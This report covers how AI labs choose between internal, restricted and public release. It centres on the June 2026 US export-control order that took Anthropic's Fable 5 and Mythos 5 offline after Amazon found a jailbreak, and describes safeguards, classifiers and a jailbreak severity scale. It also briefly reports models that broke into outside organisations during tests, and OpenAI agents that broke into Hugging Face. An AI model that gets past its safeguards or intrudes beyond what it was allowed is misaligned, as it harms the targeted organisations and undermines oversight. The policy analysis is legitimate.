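# Releasing a Stronger AI Model After Government Restrictions: Public Launch, Restricted Access or Internal Use

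## The question and the three options

Each time a company finishes training a new AI model, it has to decide who gets to use it. It can sell the model to everyone, open it to a limited set of organisations it has vetted, or keep it for its own staff. For years this was mostly a commercial decision, but in 2026 it also became a political one, because the strongest models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued a directive that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline.

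Nine days later, on 21 June, the AI commentator Andrew Curran posted that a stronger model of the same "Mythos" class had finished training and that Anthropic might keep it internal. Anthropic had not confirmed this. Its silence is weak evidence either way, although the company had been more forthcoming in March. After a default setting in its publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, it admitted that it was testing an unannounced model with select customers, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

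The best later evidence on Curran's claim is Anthropic's periodic risk report, a 186-page account of the dangers it sees in its own models, published on 14 August. In it, Anthropic disclosed two further models, which it called only Model 1 and Model 2. It rated Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and its staff were using the model heavily. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so Anthropic was presumably using Model 2 within about three and a half weeks of Curran's post.

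How much stronger Model 2 is than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on a general capability index that Anthropic tracks, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much wider on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic built the model for in-house work and did not try to give it a broad set of skills. But Anthropic itself called the step smaller than the one it had made in the spring with Mythos Preview, the first model of the class.

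Anthropic had a stronger model and kept it in-house, but nobody has shown that it was the model Curran had heard about. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. That explanation has nothing to do with the government, and outsiders cannot check it. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic specialised the model for internal tasks, but also plausible that it judged the model too dangerous to sell or worried about speeding up its competitors.

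Curran may instead have meant the model released on 1 September as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in which case he was wrong that it would stay internal. The dates also fit poorly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which is late for a model that had supposedly finished training by the 21st of that month. The match is still possible, because labs keep adjusting a model after the main training run and the rumour could refer to the end of any of those stages. Anthropic also called the new model its "latest and most capable", which may or may not take Model 2 into account. Curran's report remains unconfirmed, and Model 2 is the closest match.

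### Models and safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A successor model is a newer, more capable model from a lab whose earlier model is already known or restricted. Model 2 and Mythos 5.1 are successors to Mythos 5, but Anthropic sells access to only one of them.

Safeguards are measures around a model that block or limit dangerous uses. A lab can change them without changing the model itself. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic gives them separate names because their safeguards differ. Fable 5.1 has extra blocks on risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser ones.

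Much of that wrapping consists of classifiers, which are separate programs that flag requests or answers in a dangerous category, such as the design of a biological weapon. The lab can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the fallback for Fable 5 in June. When a user asked for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be harvesting answers to train a rival model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The underlying model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber tasks, but Anthropic found that Fable 5, with the classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

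Classifiers block some harmless work, and Anthropic accepted more of this at first in exchange for a wider safety margin. They also miss some harmful requests, and people look for ways to get past them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, for instance by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into pieces that look innocent. Jailbreaks matter more for a guarded version of a very strong model than for a weak one, because they can give users access to the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 at release, but that covers only what testers had found by 1 September, and users have had the model since then.

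### Who can use the model, and who can take it back

The three options differ in who may use the model, what they may use it for, and how easily the lab can withdraw it.

| Option | Who can use the model | For what | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the lab's own staff and systems | Writing software, research, generating training data | The lab switches the model off, and no customer loses anything |
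| Restricted access | Only organisations that the lab, or a government, has vetted | Agreed purposes such as finding and fixing software flaws, often with looser safeguards | The lab closes individual accounts or the whole programme |
| Public launch | Anyone, usually through an app or a paid programming interface | Whatever the usage policy allows and the safeguards let through | The lab shuts the service, and every customer loses it at once |

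In all three options, users send requests to a model on computers run by the lab or its cloud provider, which can still turn it off. A lab can start with internal use, move to restricted access and then to a public launch, and retreat at any point. If it instead publishes the model's files, as the developer of an open-weight model does, anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove any safeguards the developer built in.

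Withdrawing access to a model does not undo what people have already done with it. According to Axios, Anthropic found in testing that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, so a lab that takes a day to shut off a service is slow by comparison. Internal use also has lasting effects, though they are less visible. Anthropic's researchers have been using Model 2 to produce training data and write code, and both can end up in later models even if the company retires Model 2 tomorrow. A model kept in-house can also affect outsiders. SiliconANGLE noted that one of the Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during the company's own security tests had never been released.

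### How the options mix

Labs rarely stick to one option. Anthropic's Mythos class went from internal use to restricted access to a public launch in under four months. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to joanv's forum post in *joanv's shortform*. By late March select customers were testing a model, and on 7 April Anthropic announced its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations defending important software. In June the company launched Fable 5 for the public and, on the same day, offered Mythos 5 to the existing partners with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 was a guarded version of the next model in the class, launched less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release.

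Staff had access six weeks before the announced partners and more than three months before everyone else. The models a lab has on sale are an out-of-date guide to how strong its best model is.

The 5.1 release divided access even more finely. The general public gets Fable 5.1. Life scientists who pass Anthropic's verification programme get Mythos 5.1 with the biology safeguards relaxed, and at launch the company promised security researchers an equivalent arrangement "in the near future". Mythos 5.1 also runs Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses and proposes repairs for a person to review. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. These customers benefit from the less guarded version but cannot ask it open questions. This arrangement is hard to place in the table above because the customer list is broad, as in a public launch, but the permitted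 use is narrower than most vetted partners would accept.

Staged release predates all of this. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in steps during 2019, starting with the smallest version and ending with the complete model, which anyone could download. Those stages were model sizes, and OpenAI could not undo the last one. Stages are now mostly groups of users and levels of safeguard, on a service that the lab can still shut down. The reasons for holding models back have also become more specific. OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a general precaution because it did not know what effect easily produced machine-written text would have, whereas Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model had found previously unknown flaws across widely used software, which Anthropic could demonstrate. thezvi draws that contrast in *Claude Mythos*, but concedes that he was largely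 taking Anthropic's word for it.

### Who decides inside a lab

The lab's executives make the decision under a policy the lab wrote itself. This policy, usually called a safety framework, sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the lab has promised stronger protection. Before a release, the lab tests the model against those thresholds. It publishes the results in a system card, a long technical document released with the model.

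OpenAI has described most plainly how it makes release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protection a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The panel can back a release or ask for more testing or stronger protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board committee dates from May 2024 and oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

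OpenAI's two thresholds affect the choice between the options. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, so keeping it internal does not avoid the requirement. This issue arose in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity.

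Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new text set points at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees with a say over who sits on the board) could veto a big advance in capability. A later revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

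The release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a recent example of how the paperwork informs the decision. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and took input from outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, whose findings on automated AI research agreed with its own. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, the first of its two thresholds in that field. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It then released the public version with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk that the model might act against its operators' wishes from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins during its security tests, and it went ahead with the release.

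The decision to let staff use a model comes earlier and attracts much less outside attention. Anthropic reviews this decision, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review. From the published documents for Mythos Preview, one forum user, joanv, inferred that the company had completed its alignment check, the test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, within 24 hours before opening the model to staff. joanv presented this inference with question marks, but it shows how little information outsiders have about that stage.

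The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the people who apply the policy can also change it. thezvi argued that the February rewrite is a plan Anthropic can change at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic has reworded two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi had no great objection to the first change but worried that the second threshold had become too narrow, because it now covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

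## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of Project Glasswing partners. By about 10 p.m. that Friday, no customer could use either model.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

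Anthropic and the government had also quarrelled over Mythos Preview, which the company opened to selected organisations in April. (Some accounts call it Mythos 5, but that model came out in June.) The government approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) takes these details partly from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had already threatened Anthropic with such controls over foreign access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without needing the threat. Officials were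 therefore considering export controls before anyone told them about a jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials to complain that evening or the next morning, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

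The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. On the source's timeline, that deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. It took effect at once, and Anthropic shut both models down in under five hours. Later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), often attach the 90-minute deadline to the written order instead of the call.

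### How an order about foreigners reached every customer

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the relevant US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS mostly works from published lists of controlled goods and technologies, but it can use these letters to require a single company to get a licence for a particular export, without advance notice or public comment. It had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

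Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Formally, this was a licence requirement rather than a ban, and the letter explained how to apply.

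The words "wherever located" bring in the idea of a deemed export. Under American rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States may legally have exported it to that person's home country. For example, if a California firm gives a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law may treat this as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but nearly everyone else does. The letter made no exception for allies, so a British or Canadian customer was in the same position as a Russian one.

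Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign countries, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Ordinary customer accounts do not reliably show a user's nationality, and Anthropic had no way to check it as requests came in. Many business customers had also built Anthropic's models into their own software, so a foreign employee or contractor might send a request to Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic product. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. Any of these requests might have been an unlicensed export subject to criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

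The order also covered Anthropic's own staff. Many of them are foreign nationals, and for two weeks the company needed a licence to give them the models it had built. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls on staff access might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Such an order could therefore disrupt even a lab that keeps its model for internal use, because the lab would still have foreign engineers even though it had no customers to cut off. The legal case for treating access as an export is also stronger for employees than for customers, since some employees work directly with the weights.

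### Whether Commerce had the power

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' known hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis. It also says that nobody had used those grounds before for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in every country.

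There is a more basic problem, which is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The customer sends text and gets text back, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only certain employees.
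- The model's answers might qualify, because the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon could arguably meet that definition.
- Any access to the running model is the broadest reading, the closest to what Lutnick ordered and the hardest to defend.

BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if BIS already had that power.

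The second reading fits poorly with the text of the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models, without mentioning their answers or identifying any controlled item that those answers would help to build. The essay then considers an argument that Commerce might make for the third reading. If a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by questioning it at length and training a rival on its answers, which is called distillation, access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay replies that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export. The analogy is decent but imperfect. Anthropic has said repeatedly that Chinese labs already distil its models, so the risk is more than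 theoretical.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, and his guess at its legal basis proved largely right. Commentators who had read the letter were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

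Congress has not clarified much either. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office on 18 June, described the order as a significant new application of the law. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, one department acting alone can take a model off the market within hours, and the company's main recourse is to negotiate or sue.

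### What the two sides said about the cause

Reporters who saw the same letter described it differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible. Lutnick named a category of danger because the regulation requires one, but he did not specify what had prompted the order. Officials told Anthropic separately that it was the jailbreak.

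David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and used to be its AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials also called the order a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). Other officials mainly objected to the company's attitude. One told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. A source familiar with the government's thinking said "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

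Anthropic responded that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the technique was narrow and had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that withdrawing models over a flaw this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

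Several outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the model had done the kind of work that software defenders need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and cybersecurity professionals have their own reasons to want strong models on the market.

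Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also concedes that in one case the Amazon researchers obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic says it gave the same task to a range of other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, nobody had used the jailbreak to get anything that only a Mythos-class model could provide. These are Anthropic's own tests, and Amazon, which could contradict them, has said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

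Officials could accept all of this and still defend the order, because the dispute is partly about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic judged this one by what it produced, which was little, while officials seem to have been concerned about what else the safeguards were holding back. One told Axios that other companies' models were no threat to national security because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 is worse than the same output from a weaker model, because the next jailbreak might extract much more. Anthropic's answer is that a narrow jailbreak does not unlock the model's other capabilities, and that nobody had found one that did. The evidence favours Anthropic on the incident itself but is thinner on the wider worry, because failing to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours does not rule one out.

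The administration's choice of target made some people suspicious. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order as vindicating his break with Anthropic. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". Outsiders probably cannot determine whether the dispute influenced the order. The row over Mythos Preview's partners gives the government a security motive unrelated to the Pentagon contract, but it may also have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic than against another company.

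### Whether the government had agreed to the launch

Anthropic's strongest complaint is that it had told the government about the launch in advance. A source close to the company told Axios that it had given notice of the 9 June launch several times and that officials had not objected. Two days later, Axios reported that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. A person close to the company told Reuters much the same, adding that the government had helped to test Fable 5 beforehand. All three accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the first describes only a lack of objection, which is weaker than approval.

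Officials said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed on 2 June, a week before the launch. That order set up voluntary cooperation on new models, so it is unclear how the company violated it. Even if Anthropic did have approval, it lasted only until officials learned something new, which took two days.

### How the controls came off

Technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most specialists think no lab can currently build. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting a different deal, under which the two sides would develop a way to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous enough to matter.

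The government first eased the order on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. He lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, Anthropic described these organisations as US bodies that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

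Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government's main worry was who might get hold of the model. Commerce could review and approve a list of partners for Mythos 5, but it could not vet the general public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards.

Anthropic therefore worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how the model would stand up to a new one.

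The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their view also covers the safeguards Fable 5 had on 12 June, which is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to take the model offline.

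On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote in his letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models and to work with the US government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, which relied on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

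Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments on the same day. It promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would score low on at least the first measure, by Anthropic's account of the report.

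Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July, and access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow. The controls had been in force for 18 days. Mythos 5 was available again only to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### What the order left alone

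Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout, including Opus 4.8, which many customers could use in place of Fable 5. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but also referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could be read to include Mythos Preview, the April model. Anthropic read the letter narrowly and said no other model was affected.

The published wording also did not restrict training. Lutnick required a licence to export, re-export or transfer two finished models, which does not cover building a new one on the company's own computers. Anthropic's foreign staff lost the use of its two best released models for two weeks, which may have slowed their work, but the company kept developing others. Andrew Curran posted about a finished successor on 21 June, in the middle of the shutdown, and Anthropic's staff were presumably using Model 2 by mid-July.

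The order also did not cover models that Anthropic had not announced, and would not until Commerce sent another letter, which it can do without a notice period. On 26 June Lutnick had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements on the two models already named, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. During the first weekend, an unnamed official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, which was the closest thing to a rule for later models to emerge that weekend.

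## Which rules reach a model that has not been announced

A lab that has trained a model and told nobody about it has fewer rules to follow than a lab about to sell one. Most rules in 2026 depended on what a lab did with a model, such as sending it abroad or letting customers use it, and very few applied just because the model existed. A lab should therefore check what triggers each rule before choosing between internal use, restricted access and a public launch.

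### Export control

The June order is no longer in force. While it was, it was unclear whether it covered models other than the two it named, and no court ruled on the question. The government could have argued that the letter's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" covered any later model sold under either name. On that reading, Claude Fable 5.1 would have needed a licence if the order had still been in force in September. The phrase fits Model 2 less well because that model has neither name in public, though it may be closer to what worried officials.

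Because the lab chooses its models' names, they are a weak basis for control. Commerce would therefore probably write a new letter for a successor instead of applying an old one to it. It would have to identify the model, cite a legal ground and notify the company, which it could do as quickly as it did in June.

Officials may find it harder to establish legal grounds for restricting an unreleased model. One of the provisions Lutnick used depends on the risk of a model reaching foreign military intelligence, and in June officials could point to a jailbreak in a product that anyone could use. For a model that only staff can use, they would have to point to another way it could get out, such as poor security around the weights. They would also have to know that the model exists, which Anthropic has made easier by disclosing Model 2 and promising government testers earlier access to new models.

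Lawyers disagree most about public launches and least about internal use. Export controls can apply even to a model used only inside the lab. Giving foreign staff access to the weights fits the idea of a deemed export fairly well, and a lab with offices abroad may also be making ordinary exports. With restricted access, Commerce can approve a list of partners, as it did for Mythos 5. A lab risks the largest loss with a public launch, but the government's legal case is weakest there.

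A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) predicts that, after the June order, BIS may keep using company-specific letters for new model releases, and warns that this makes the rules volatile and open to sudden reversal. The article also notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. With that information, Anthropic might be able to respond to a future order by cutting off only foreign users, though they could still use the model indirectly through business customers' software.

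Commerce could also publish a general rule, which would cover unannounced models without naming them. The Biden administration did this in January 2025, when BIS put controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. Because a rule of that kind depends on the computing used in training, a lab could tell whether its model was covered before training ended, whereas under the letters it finds out when the letter arrives.

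### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the June order, is a separate measure with a different legal basis. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the pre-release review. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

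The order does not define a covered frontier model. It directs the agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A lab therefore cannot check its own results against the threshold, and can reliably find out whether a model is covered only by asking.

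The text also limits the test to hacking ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not qualify, whatever the lab's own safety framework required. Lawfare points out that the order assigns the review to the security agencies instead of the civilian standards office that had done the government's testing until then. The order names Commerce only as a department to consult, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

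#### When the 30 days run

Under the order, a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many accounts describe the timing differently. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts the 30 days before a model is "released more broadly", and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* puts them before public release. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keep the wording about partners.

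The difference matters to any lab that releases in stages. Suppose a lab plans to open a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government can start testing on 30 January if the testing period is counted back from partner access, but only on 2 March, when the partners already have the model, if it is counted back from the public launch. The text supports the earlier date, because the word "other" implies that the government is one of the trusted partners and that it goes first.

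The published order is less clear about a lab that wants to skip the partners and sell to everyone at once. Read literally, it counts the 30 days back from the partner release, and in this case there is none. The sensible reading is that the 30 days come before the first release to anyone outside the lab, because the purpose is to let officials see the model before others do. This is an inference, and the order does not settle it.

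The 30 days are also a maximum. The draft that the White House rejected in May would have allowed up to 90, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR. Under the order, the government gets access and helps choose partners, but section 3 contains no step at which officials approve or reject the release. The order expressly says that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

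The order's review starts 30 days before a model's release, so it never starts for a model that a lab keeps in-house. The lab may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the order doesn't require it to. Even when a lab plans to release a model to customers, its staff can have the model long before the government does. If the order had existed when Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview partners on 7 April, the 30 days would have begun around 8 March, when the company's staff had already been using the model for nearly two weeks.

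Older agreements between labs and the Commerce Department work in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service quotes the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as giving NIST major new models "prior to and following their public release". Commerce added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements are also voluntary, and the quoted wording ties access to a public release, which a model like Model 2 will never have.

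### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August the White House said that it had finished the framework by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it would not describe the contents, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process and the threshold. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also reported that the framework was finished, without giving details.

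Staff from the invited companies read the text at the White House the next day. They could not scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory, as Axios reported in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies that were not invited know even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that they may stay out of the review because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

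Everything publicly known about the document comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. This definition is broader and vaguer than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. One source told Axios that the government is in effect telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

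The framework leaves out open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order has no such exception. The exclusion is odd on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, but it may reflect the limits of a voluntary scheme. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for the leading Chinese open models, whose developers have no reason to cooperate with Washington.

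Companies reportedly heard that they should submit models as close to public release as possible, not early versions, which suggests that officials are not asking for models a lab has no plans to sell. But during the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios did not specify whose employees. A limit on government staff would protect the lab's secrets, while a limit on the lab's own staff would interrupt internal use for up to a month, giving a lab that relies on its best model for research a reason to delay or avoid the review. A lab should find out whose employees the limit covers before it submits a model.

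The framework also has no process for publicly reporting accidents that advanced models cause before release. This gap became conspicuous after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. The break-in happened before any release, when the review had not started and no customer was watching.

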